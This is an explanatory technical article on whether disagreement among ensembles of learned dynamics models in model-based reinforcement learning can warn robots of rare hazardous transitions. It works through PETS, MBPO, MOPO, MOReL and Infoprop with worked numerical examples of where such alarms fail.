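# Can ensemble disagreement in dynamics models detect rare hazardous transitions?

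## Learned dynamics models and rare hazards

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot, learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to decide what to do. It predicts with a dynamics model, which takes the current state and an action and returns the next state or a probability distribution over next states. Engineers often train several such models for the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data do not determine the correct prediction. Disagreement might also warn of hazardous transitions, which are steps from one state to the next that cause large or irreversible loss. These transitions tend to be rare in the data, and a signal designed to find gaps in the data may or may not detect them.

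For a robot arm, the state might be its joint angles and speeds and the position of the object it is holding, and the action might be a set of motor commands. The training data are a log of transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. Training adjusts the model until its prediction f(s, a) is as close as possible to s′ on average over the log. Many recent authors use "world model" for the larger models of this kind, some of which predict whole video frames.

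### From predictions to actions

Each prediction covers one step. To look further ahead, the agent feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next intended action, and repeats. The resulting imagined trajectory is called a rollout.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes PETS, a method that chooses actions from rollouts in a typical way. At each step, the planner proposes many candidate sequences of actions, rolls each one out in the model and adds up the predicted reward. It then concentrates its search around the sequences that scored well. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes where it ended up, and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Constant replanning limits the damage from small prediction errors, because every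 new plan starts from the real state, but it doesn't protect against an action that the robot cannot undo.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of rollouts besides planning. The first is to train a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The policy keeps behavior it learned from the model's errors, even if it never uses the model again. The second is to test a policy inside the model instead of in the world. Waymo (2026), which operates self-driving cars, uses a learned world model to simulate events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, because it could hardly record enough of them on real roads.

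Planning and policy training both search for actions that score well in the model, so they select actions the model wrongly rates highly as well as actions that are good. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call it model exploitation when the agent settles on behaviour that earns a high return in the model and a lower one in reality. If the model has left out a danger, the dangerous route scores better than it should, and the planner is more likely to choose it.

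### Why one rare error can outweigh many small ones

A standard training objective gives an error of a given size the same weight whether the recorded transition was harmless or ruinous for the robot. As a result, a model can score well on accuracy and still lead to poor performance, as Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They took a dynamics model for cartpole, a standard simulated task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, and altered the network's last layer to lower the reward without lowering the model's likelihood score on validation data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. They searched for such a model deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. However, a later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based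 Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), describes predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, built a case closer to a rare hazard. A simulated cart can roll left towards a reward of 0.3 or right towards a reward of 1.0, but a wall blocks the way to the larger reward. A planner with the true physics goes left. A planner whose model was exact except that it lacked the wall drove right and spent every episode stuck against it, losing essentially all the return it could have earned. The loss did not shrink when Aguilar Martín moved the wall further away, even when randomly chosen actions reached it in only about one run in 400, because the planner still drove towards the reward behind it. The larger reward lay directly behind the model's one mistake, and the planner would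 have been less likely to drive into a hazard in a corner with nothing to gain.

A robot stuck against a wall loses some reward, but other failures lose far more than any ordinary step can earn, so even a tiny probability of one can dominate the expected return. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the car's accident rate exceeds one in 100 million miles, the company would do better not to deploy it. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower, the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles, because showing by plain random testing that a failure probability is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials.

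In the same paper, a simulated humanoid trained for about 300,000 episodes to stand without falling still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who started it from random poses would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. Uesato and colleagues warn that shorter tests create a "false sense of safety". They evaluated the finished agent, but the same arithmetic applies to the log from which a dynamics model learns, so a log much shorter than 1/ε will usually contain no instance of the failure.

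### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's prediction of the next state can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data of the same kind one collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it with a coin flip, where even the best possible model can only give probabilities for heads and tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. The paper's example is the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone told that it means either "head" or "tail" may be as unsure as they would be about the coin, but they can remove that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

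A team could train five copies of a dynamics model, each from a different random starting point and on a different resampling of the same log. Training brings their predictions together where the log has plenty of data, but the predictions can diverge where it has none. A wide spread may therefore reveal epistemic uncertainty, while noise that all five have learned equally well leaves their average predictions close together.

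The copies are the members of an ensemble. Their disagreement is the spread of their predictions for the same state and action. Unless stated otherwise, disagreement here means the spread of the predicted means.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not always clear, partly because reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* gives the example of a learner who knows that a coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left. Ensemble methods use the first definition by choice rather than necessity.

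A second criticism, more directly relevant to hazards, is that disagreement does not measure harm. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes defining uncertainty relative to a decision, as the loss one still expects after choosing the best action given one's beliefs. This quantity is the variance when the loss is squared prediction error, but not when the loss is damage to a robot. A set of predicted positions has the same spread whether those positions lie on open floor or beyond the edge of a platform, so an alarm based on disagreement also needs a specification of which outcomes are harmful.

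### Two kinds of hazard

A delivery robot might learn its dynamics model on a warehouse floor without ever driving near the ledge of the loading bay. If it drives over the ledge, it will fall every time. This is a rare-input hazard, in which harm reliably follows from states and actions that are rare or absent in the data. The ledge is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the model's training data.

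A robot arm that lifts the same part all day faces a different problem. Its grip slips once in 1,000 lifts, even though its sensors register the same state and its motor commands are the same each time. This is a rare-outcome hazard, one that occurs with small probability at states and actions that are common in the data. Unlike the delivery robot, which could learn what a ledge does from more visits, the arm cannot learn to predict which lift will slip from more lifts. More lifts can still improve its estimate of how often slips happen, and that estimate is subject to epistemic uncertainty.

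Whether a hazard is a rare outcome or a rare input depends partly on what the robot can sense. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes of data that look partly random because they overlap can separate cleanly once the learner receives one more measurement. If every slip happens when a film of oil covers the part, an oil sensor turns the rare outcome into a rare input.

Much larger models already have trouble with missed grasps. O'Shei (2026), in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps*, describes a test from the WorldOracle benchmark in which a real arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, while a world model generated video of the gripper lifting the fruit. O'Shei attributes such errors to training on demonstrations, which mostly show success. The example illustrates a bias towards the common outcome, but one video is not enough to tell whether the hazard was random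 or followed from some detail of the approach.

What the log contains about a hazard matters as much as its type. Three cases need separate treatment:

- The robot has never visited the input. The ledge belongs here, and the open question is whether the members will disagree about a place on which none of them has data.
- The input is common, but the hazard has not yet occurred. The arm has made hundreds of lifts and every one has held. The members have plenty of data, all of it reassuring.
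- The hazard has occurred a few times. The log contains a handful of slips among a great many ordinary lifts, and the outcome depends on what training makes of them.

### A worked example and the demands on a detector

Putting numbers on the grip example lets us compare methods on equal terms. Suppose a robot has tried one action in one state 1,000 times. The next state usually varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. With probability 0.001, it instead jumps by 10 units, or 100 standard deviations, causing a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from these jumps is therefore 10 per try, so a robot that gains less than 10 from each try would do better on average to avoid the action.

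Which case the robot is in depends only on its log. If tries are independent and an event has probability r on each, the chance that it never occurs in N tries is (1 − r)^N, a formula that Aguilar Martín uses for tests of learned models. With r = 0.001 and N = 1,000, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the log contains no jumps, a 37 per cent chance that it contains exactly one, and a 26 per cent chance that it contains two or more. Two robots with the same hardware that have tried the action equally often can therefore have quite different evidence about it.

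A useful detector must warn before the hazard occurs. A jump of a hundred standard deviations is easy to recognise afterwards, but by then the robot has suffered the loss. For the ledge, the warning must also come while the robot still has room to stop. Wang and colleagues note that a monitor can raise a correct alarm too late, after the robot has passed the point from which its backup plan was known to work.

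A fixed ensemble's disagreement depends only on the state and the action, so it is the same on all 1,000 tries of the grip and cannot identify the one that will slip. We could at most expect it to distinguish this action from a harmless one that has the same scatter of 0.1 but never produces a jump.

The detector would also have to raise few false alarms. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a false alarm once in every thousand decisions would interrupt it 36 times an hour. Good average calibration, meaning that stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur, does not guarantee a low enough false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues point out that the calibration studies they survey do not establish calibration on rare hazards or on the plans that a planner selects.

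*When World Models Lie* (2026) compares several safety methods on a robot arm working near a vase, under conditions that had changed since training. One of them, UNISafe, uses ensemble disagreement to recognise unfamiliar states, which it treats as unsafe. It had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it was too cautious. It classified states as unfamiliar so often that the safety policy kept taking over, and the robot frequently stalled before finishing its task.

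## How PETS and MBPO separate noise from disagreement

Disagreement can warn of missing data only if the ensemble separates it from noise. The usual way to do this comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), a planning method by Chua and colleagues. MBPO (model-based policy optimization) uses nearly the same ensemble to train a policy, and several later uncertainty scores use the outputs of ensembles with this design.

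### How PETS trains its members

PETS begins with one trial of random actions. It trains five neural networks on the recorded transitions, uses them to control the robot in the next trial, adds the new transitions to the data and trains again.

PETS trains each ensemble member on a bootstrap resample of the log, made by drawing N transitions at random with replacement from the N recorded, so some transitions appear several times and others never. A given transition is missing from a resample with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.37 for a large log. If the log contains a single slip of the grip, the chance that all five members train on it is only about 10 per cent.

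For a given state and action, member b outputs a mean μ_b and a variance σ_b² for each component of the next state. Together they define a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one component, leaving out constants, is

Σ_n [ (μ(s_n, a_n) − s′_n)² / σ²(s_n, a_n) + log σ²(s_n, a_n) ]

The fraction reduces the penalty for an error when the member predicts a large variance, and the logarithm adds a penalty for large variance. If the same state and action recur many times with varying outcomes, the loss is lowest when μ equals the average outcome and σ² equals the average squared deviation from it. Each member therefore learns the noise level from the data, and can learn a different level for each input.

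Chua and colleagues consider a Gaussian reasonable if the noise has a single peak. The noise in the grip example has two peaks, one for ordinary lifts and one for the rare jump.

### Splitting the variance

We can treat the five members as one predictor by picking a member at random and then drawing the next state from its Gaussian. Let μ̄ be the average of the B predicted means. For member b, the expected value of s′² is σ_b² + μ_b², so for the whole ensemble it is the average of those sums. Subtracting μ̄² gives the variance:

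Var(s′) = (1/B) Σ_b σ_b² + (1/B) Σ_b (μ_b − μ̄)²

The law of total variance splits the ensemble's predictive variance into two parts. The average predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means, which is the squared disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts how many metres it will travel in the next second. It has often driven over a wet stretch of floor, where its wheels slip by varying amounts, but it has never driven on a certain ramp. Its five members might predict the following:

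| Member | Wet floor, mean | Wet floor, variance | Ramp, mean | Ramp, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0.03 |

On the wet floor, the predicted variances average 0.10 and the variance of the means is 0.0002. On the ramp, the predicted variances average 0.02 and the variance of the means is 0.08. The total is about 0.10 in both places, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The split suggests that driving on the ramp would remove most of the uncertainty there, while more driving on the wet floor would remove almost none.

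The split is less reliable on the ramp, however. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, because training only constrains it on recorded inputs. In their experiments it occasionally fell to zero or grew towards infinity. They therefore kept it between the lowest and highest variances predicted on the training data. These bounds prevent extreme values, but the ramp's average of 0.02 could still as easily have been 0.01 or 0.10.

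The loss doesn't constrain the predicted means on unfamiliar inputs either, so disagreement there depends on the members generalizing in different ways. Chua and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 points from a noisy sine curve, with the middle left out. Two members agreed near the points and tended to diverge away from them.

### Two ways to sample a rollout

To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, it gives each particle's state and the next action to one member of the ensemble and draws the particle's new state from that member's Gaussian. The particles approximate the range of futures the ensemble predicts.

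Chua and colleagues describe two versions of this procedure. In TS1, PETS picks a new member at random for every particle at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout. They justify TS∞ by pointing out that the true dynamics do not change between steps, so each member can represent one consistent hypothesis about them.

Only TS∞ keeps aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separable over a whole rollout. At the end, one can group the particles by ensemble member. The average variance within the groups is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the group means is the epistemic part. TS1 doesn't allow this grouping because every particle has passed through a mixture of members.

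Suppose that five members predict advances of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres per step, all without noise. After ten steps of TS∞, the particles are at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 metres. Their variance is 2, all of it from disagreement between members. Under TS1, each particle adds up ten random choices among the five advances, and high choices partly cancel low ones. The particles cluster around 10 metres with a variance of 0.2. A single model that predicted an advance of 1 metre per step with a noise variance of 0.02 would give the same mean and variance, so TS1 makes the disagreement look like noise and also reduces the variance it produces tenfold.

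A designer who uses TS1 can still split the variance at each step, using the means and variances that the members output before sampling, but can't split it for the trajectory as a whole.

### Why PETS has no alarm

PETS scores a candidate sequence by its expected reward. With P particles, the score is

Σ_t (1/P) Σ_p r(s_t^p, a_t)

where s_t^p is the state of particle p at step t. The formula has no penalty for disagreement, and PETS has no threshold above which the robot stops. Chua and colleagues mention that epistemic uncertainty could direct exploration, but leave that for future work.

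Disagreement therefore affects a plan only through the particles' rewards. If the robot earns the same reward whether it travels 0.6 or 1.4 metres along the ramp, the planner scores the ramp as if the members agreed. If one member predicts a fall from the ledge, and the reward function subtracts 10,000 for a fall, that member's particles lower the score by about 2,000, probably enough to make the planner choose another route. If no member predicts the fall, the score includes no penalty for it, however much the members disagree about harmless details.

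Twenty particles are also too few to reveal a rare outcome reliably. Even if every member had learned the 1-in-1,000 slip probability exactly, only about 2 per cent of 20-particle evaluations of a single lift would include a slip.

Longer rollouts don't solve this. Chua and colleagues observe that the particles spread out over time, so the expected reward depends less and less on later actions, and outcomes the model can't predict have little effect on the plan. This makes PETS less sensitive to a planning horizon that is too long, but a robot may still drive into a stretch of its route that the model couldn't predict.

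PETS is still a successful controller. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model. Ensembles of probabilistic networks earned more reward than single networks or ensembles without predicted variance on every task except cartpole, while the choice of sampling scheme made little difference. These results support modelling both uncertainties for control, but the experiments measured reward and did not test whether disagreement predicts danger.

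### What MBPO changes

MBPO, from *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019), uses a similar ensemble to train a policy instead of planning at every step. It selects real states from the log, rolls the current policy forward k steps from each, and trains the policy on the imagined transitions. Practical versions mix in real transitions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a ratio of roughly 5 to 20 imagined transitions for each real one once the model is good enough.

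Starting from real states keeps rollouts short, which limits how much errors can build up. On some tasks, the rollout length k was 1 throughout training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it rose from 1 to 15 as the model improved. Janner and colleagues found that single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on Hopper, while 200-step rollouts gave worse policies and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from.

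They also derived a bound on how far the real return can fall below the return from these branched rollouts. The shortfall is at most

2 r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward size, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. ε_π is how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m bounds the average difference between the model's predicted distribution and the true one. Longer rollouts shrink the terms with ε_π but increase the term with ε_m. Under a more pessimistic version of the bound, the best choice is k = 0, which means not using the model. To justify short rollouts, Janner and colleagues measured how the model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

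The bound also shows that a small average error guarantees little about hazards. In the grip example, a model that omits the 1-in-1,000 jump but is otherwise exact has an error of only 0.001 on that action. But r_max must be at least 10,000 to account for the loss, so with k = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last term alone allows a shortfall of 2,000.

MBPO picks a member at random for each prediction, as TS1 does. This makes no difference in single-step rollouts, but longer rollouts mix disagreement with noise, as described above.

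Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) report in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MBPO also trains seven members but uses only the five most accurate on validation data, and that nobody has explained this choice. If the validation data contain no hazards, the selection cannot favour a member for predicting hazards well.

### Whether MBPO's members resample the data

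Resampling determines which ensemble members learn from a hazard that appears only once in the log. Janner and colleagues call their model a "bootstrap ensemble" and say that bootstrapping captures epistemic uncertainty. In the method's code repository, *Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Janner, Fu and colleagues describe the modelling code as a slightly modified version of the PETS implementation. Both descriptions suggest that the original MBPO resamples the log for each member, as PETS does.

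Later descriptions and implementations vary in how they treat bootstrapping. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the ensemble as bootstrapped, but attributes the differences between members to their initial weights and training batches. OmniSafe (2023), a code library that reimplements the MBPO and PETS model, does not resample the data. It gives every member all the training transitions, in a different random order for each member.

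Two MBPO ensembles can therefore treat the same slip differently. With resampling, each member has about a 37 per cent chance of never training on it. In OmniSafe's version, either every member trains on it or none does, because the code holds out the same validation data for the whole ensemble.

### Scores built on the members' outputs

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn from a fixed log without further trials, so it cannot discover by experience that its model is wrong. MOPO and MOReL, two offline methods from 2020, discourage the policy from entering regions where the model may be unreliable. MOPO, which builds on MBPO, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward. MOReL's theory sends the imagined agent to a terminal state with a negative reward once the model's error is too large. Neither method can measure the true error from the log, so both substitute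 a score that they calculate from the ensemble. Lu and colleagues compare these scores with the ensemble standard deviation:

- MOPO uses the maximum predicted variance, max_i ‖Σ_i(s, a)‖_F. Here Σ_i is member i's matrix of predicted variances, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- MOReL uses the maximum pairwise difference, max_{i,j} ‖μ_i(s, a) − μ_j(s, a)‖₂, which is the distance between the two predicted means that lie furthest apart.
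- The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, √[ (1/B) Σ_b σ_b² + (1/B) Σ_b (μ_b − μ̄)² ].

Applied to the wet floor and the ramp, they give quite different results:

| Score | Wet floor | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, maximum predicted variance | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| MOReL, maximum pairwise difference | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of the means only | 0.01 | 0.28 |

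MOPO's penalty does not measure disagreement, because five identical copies of one network would produce the same penalty as the network alone. In the example, the penalty is almost four times as high on the familiar wet floor as on the unknown ramp. On the ramp, it also depends on the predicted variance that Chua and colleagues found to be arbitrary. Even so, Lu and colleagues found that the penalty rose with prediction error in their benchmarks.

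MOReL's score measures disagreement and correctly singles out the ramp. Because the score is a maximum, adding a member can raise it but never lower it, so a threshold chosen for five members may be too strict for ten. The ensemble standard deviation adds noise and disagreement together, so it cannot distinguish the wet floor from the ramp. That may be acceptable for a penalty meant to discourage all unpredictable actions, but it is a drawback for detecting missing data.

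### How Infoprop separates them inside a rollout

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that TS1 rollouts scatter much more widely than the real system, even in a simple random walk, because each step adds the effect of switching between members to the system's own noise. Their method, Infoprop, estimates and removes this extra scatter, and stops the rollout when the members' predictions carry too little information about the real system.

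For a single state component, each step works as follows. Infoprop first combines the members' Gaussians into one estimate of the real dynamics, giving more weight to members with a smaller predicted variance:

v = 1 / [ (1/B) Σ_b 1/σ_b² ]

m = v · (1/B) Σ_b μ_b/σ_b²

The combined mean is m, and the estimated noise variance is v. Disagreement is measured by the spread of the members' means around m, d = (1/B) Σ_b (μ_b − m)². Infoprop then draws a next state ŝ from a randomly chosen member, as in TS1, and treats the real noise in ŝ as signal and the disagreement as interference. The corrected next state has mean m + K(ŝ − m) and variance (1 − K)v, where K = v/(v + d).

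On the wet floor, K is about 0.998, so Infoprop leaves the draw almost unchanged. On the ramp, v is about 0.016 and d about 0.089, so K is about 0.15 and Infoprop keeps only 15 per cent of the draw's distance from the combined mean. Over many draws, the corrected states have a variance of v, as they would if the members had not disagreed.

The variance (1 − K)v measures the uncertainty that remains about the real next state once the draw is known. It is about 0.0002 on the wet floor and 0.013 on the ramp. Infoprop converts this variance into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and ends the rollout if the entropy exceeds either of two thresholds. The threshold for a single step catches a sudden move into unfamiliar states, and the threshold for the sum over all steps catches small errors that accumulate over a long rollout.

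With these changes, Frauenknecht and colleagues obtained much longer usable rollouts on standard simulated tasks and better results than earlier methods of the same type. They also report in their 2026 paper that a policy trained with Infoprop learned to race a small unicycle robot from 11 minutes of real driving and outperformed a conventional model predictive controller.

Ending an imagined rollout keeps unreliable predictions out of the policy's training data, but it doesn't warn a robot or, by itself, train the policy to avoid the place where the rollout ended. The 2026 paper proposes treating departure from the trusted region as a failure, which would give the policy an incentive to stay inside that region.

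The stopping rule can also fail if the predicted variances collapse on an unfamiliar input. Because (1 − K)v can never exceed v, the entropy then falls, and the rollout may continue even though the ensemble members disagree widely. The lower bound PETS places on predicted variance reduces this risk. Designers can also define the trusted region with another measure, such as the average divergence between each member's distribution and that of the whole ensemble.

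Infoprop also assumes that, within the trusted region, the members do not underestimate the real noise and have no shared bias in their means. A random walk with plenty of data meets these conditions fairly well. But if all five members wrongly predict that the floor continues past the ledge, d is close to zero and the entropy stays low, so the imagined robot keeps driving.

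## Hazards that are missing from the data

A log can lack a hazard because the robot has never been where the hazard is, or because the robot has been there often but the hazard has not yet occurred. An ensemble usually gives some warning of unvisited places because they are unfamiliar, but that warning has little to do with harm. It gives no warning of a rare outcome that has not yet occurred at a familiar input.

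### Why members diverge where there are no data

Training constrains a model's predictions only at recorded inputs. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine wave and a polynomial that closely approximates it over one period. The two curves could not be distinguished using any realistic sample from that period, but they soon separate outside it. For any finite range of data, infinitely many processes match the data to any fixed tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside that range.

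Each ensemble member learns one of these continuations, partly determined by its random starting weights and resampled log. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) gives toy examples in which two classifiers agree on every training point but disagree completely in the gaps between those points. These examples show that members can diverge, but not that ordinary training makes them do so.

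ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and rise in a straight line for positive ones. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, a two-layer ReLU network's predictions quickly approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. If the ensemble members' lines have different slopes, their disagreement grows with distance from the data.

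Suppose the delivery robot's log ends before the ledge. Up to that point, all five members predict an advance of 1 metre in the next second. For each metre beyond it, their predictions change by −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, so the disagreement is about 0.03 after 1 metre and 0.14 after 5 metres. If the log ends 5 metres short of the ledge, disagreement at the ledge is ten times the 0.014 found on the familiar wet floor. If the log ends 20 centimetres short, disagreement at the ledge is only 0.006, and the robot has almost no warning. No member predicts a fall in either case, because all five model a robot that keeps rolling across a level floor.

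Disagreement doesn't always increase with error. For one family of latent world models, which predict in a compressed representation of images, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.678 near the data, but 0.027 under random actions.

### Removing data on purpose

The most direct way to test whether missing data raise disagreement is to delete part of a log and retrain. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) did this in *BCPPO* with ensembles of five cost predictors. These networks estimate the total future cost of an action and are not dynamics models, so the experiment bears on dynamics models only by analogy.

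Hou and colleagues took 15 trained policies for three simulated tasks and recorded 20 episodes from each. They used 70 per cent of the episodes for training and kept the rest for testing. In one version they deleted the 20 per cent of training transitions whose observation vectors had the largest norm. In another they deleted the top 20 per cent along a random direction in state-action space. They trained a control ensemble of the same design on the same number of transitions, drawn at random from all the training episodes.

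They then checked whether disagreement was higher in the omitted region than elsewhere in the test episodes. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen transition from the region has higher disagreement than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Omitted region | AUC, control | AUC, region removed | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
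| Largest observations | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.168 (0.118 to 0.218) |
| Top of a random direction | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.099 (0.044 to 0.153) |

Because the sample sizes were matched, the effect cannot be explained by less data making the predictors less stable. Hou and colleagues also tested whether noisy training targets could have the same effect. They retrained the control ensemble, which still had examples from the region, after adding random noise to its targets with a standard deviation as large as that of the targets. Removing the region gave a higher AUC than adding this noise, by 0.126 for large observations and 0.110 for the random direction. In each version, 13 of the 15 policies showed this difference. The result for one of the three tasks, taken alone, was inconclusive.

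This is good evidence that disagreement responds to missing data itself, but the response is moderate. At an AUC of 0.753, a transition from the omitted region still scores below an ordinary one in about a quarter of comparisons. Both deletions removed an outer edge of the data, where predictors have to extrapolate, and neither left a gap surrounded by remaining data.

The deletions barely changed how well disagreement ranked the predictors' actual errors. For large observations, the correlation rose by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hou and colleagues suggest this is because all five predictors learn from the same training targets and so share any bias in them. They warn that disagreement is neither "a tail-event probability nor a guaranteed error bound", and that it does not cover random hazards at inputs with plenty of data.

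### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different properties

Some agents seek out disagreement. In Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives a bonus for actions about which its models disagree, because those actions should teach it the most. The bonus is the expected information gain,

EIG(s, a) = H[average of the members' distributions] − average of H[each member's distribution]

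where H is entropy. The formula compares the members' whole distributions instead of only their means. If all members predict the same distribution, however noisy, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero.

Caron and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the information gain from new transitions shrinks to zero as data accumulate. An explorer needs this property, but it means the signal can fade where danger remains. If a robot had survived 500 falls from the ledge, its ensemble's disagreement about the next fall would be close to zero, even though the drop would be just as high. To avoid the ledge, the robot would then have to rely on its models' prediction of the fall and on a reward function that penalises falling.

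A planner that avoids disagreement may even run into hazards more often. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot with a laser distance sensor among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot collided in 26 per cent of 200 episodes without a risk penalty, and in 34 per cent with the heaviest penalty on disagreement. Disagreement correlated only weakly with collision risk (0.108) and had an AUC of 0.60 for recognising collisions. With the same model and planner, a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut the collision rate to 1 per cent.

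According to Wang, the disagreement penalty pushed the robot towards predictable routes, which ran close to obstacles in narrow corridors. Chance may account for part of the increase, which was 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, but there is no sign of the reduction the penalty was meant to produce. Wang limits the finding to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face abrupt losses, and expects such penalties to work better in fully observed, smooth tasks.

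The opposite error is to treat everything unfamiliar as unsafe, which made the robot arm in *When World Models Lie* stall.

### A hazardous pocket among familiar states

A small hazard surrounded by familiar, safe states is harder to detect than the ledge, which lies at the outer edge of the robot's experience. Suppose a corridor has an open floor hatch 30 centimetres long. The robot has driven up to it from both ends many times but always stopped short, so the log has dense data on either side and none over the hatch.

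Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, explain what a very wide network with one hidden layer does in such a gap. Before training, the network computes a random function. Training adds a correction that makes the result fit the data, and this is approximately the correction with the least total curvature of all those that would fit. With a common choice of random starting weights and a single input, the correction is a cubic spline, which is a smooth curve.

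Two members therefore differ in the gap only by the part of their random starting functions that the spline cannot reproduce. If the data on both sides are dense, this remainder's typical size is proportional to the gap's width to the power 1.5, so shrinking the gap to a tenth of its width cuts the disagreement by a factor of about 32. If members disagree by 0.2 metres in the middle of an unvisited stretch 3 metres long, they disagree by about 0.006 metres over the hatch. That is less than half their disagreement on the wet floor, which the robot crosses every day. Deeper networks with many inputs need not follow this formula exactly, but the same preference for smooth functions reduces disagreement in any small pocket.

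Better uncertainty estimates in the gap would help only partly. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compared methods on two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. The error bars from a slow but accurate method of Bayesian inference widened between the clusters, while those from a faster approximation stayed about as narrow as they were within the clusters. Even the wider bars surround a smooth curve, so a sudden drop of several metres would lie far outside them.

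Pockets can also exist among actions at a single familiar place. As Wang and colleagues note, a dataset may contain many views of a scene but few outcomes of a particular action there. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) produced this situation with a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They trained a latent world model on collision-free drives around an obstacle. The drives covered the area near the obstacle more densely than any other, but almost every recorded steering command there turned the vehicle away, because a drive with any other command would have ended in a collision and been excluded.

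The model learned that steering has little effect near the obstacle, although its real effect is the same everywhere. When Yu and colleagues moved the steering commands progressively further from the recorded ones, the true outcomes changed much more than the predicted ones. Ensemble disagreement tended to rise with this distance, but it fell over part of the range. The ensemble members all underestimated the effect of steering near the obstacle, and disagreement cannot measure an error that all members share.

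Yu and colleagues also derive a condition under which an alarm misses such errors. It applies to alarm scores calculated from the predicted next state. Let d be the distance between an action and a recorded one. The true next state changes by at least m for each unit of d, and the prediction by at most L, with L smaller than m. The prediction error is then at least (m − L)d − ε₀, where ε₀ is the error at the recorded action. The alarm score rises by at most KLd, where K is its sensitivity to the prediction. If the score starts at a margin γ below the alarm threshold, every nearby action with

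(E + ε₀) / (m − L) < d ≤ γ / (KL)

has an error greater than E and triggers no alarm. With m = 1, L = 0.2, K = 1, ε₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, for example, all actions between 0.5 and 1 unit away have errors above 0.35 and pass unnoticed. The less the model responds to the action, the wider this blind range becomes.

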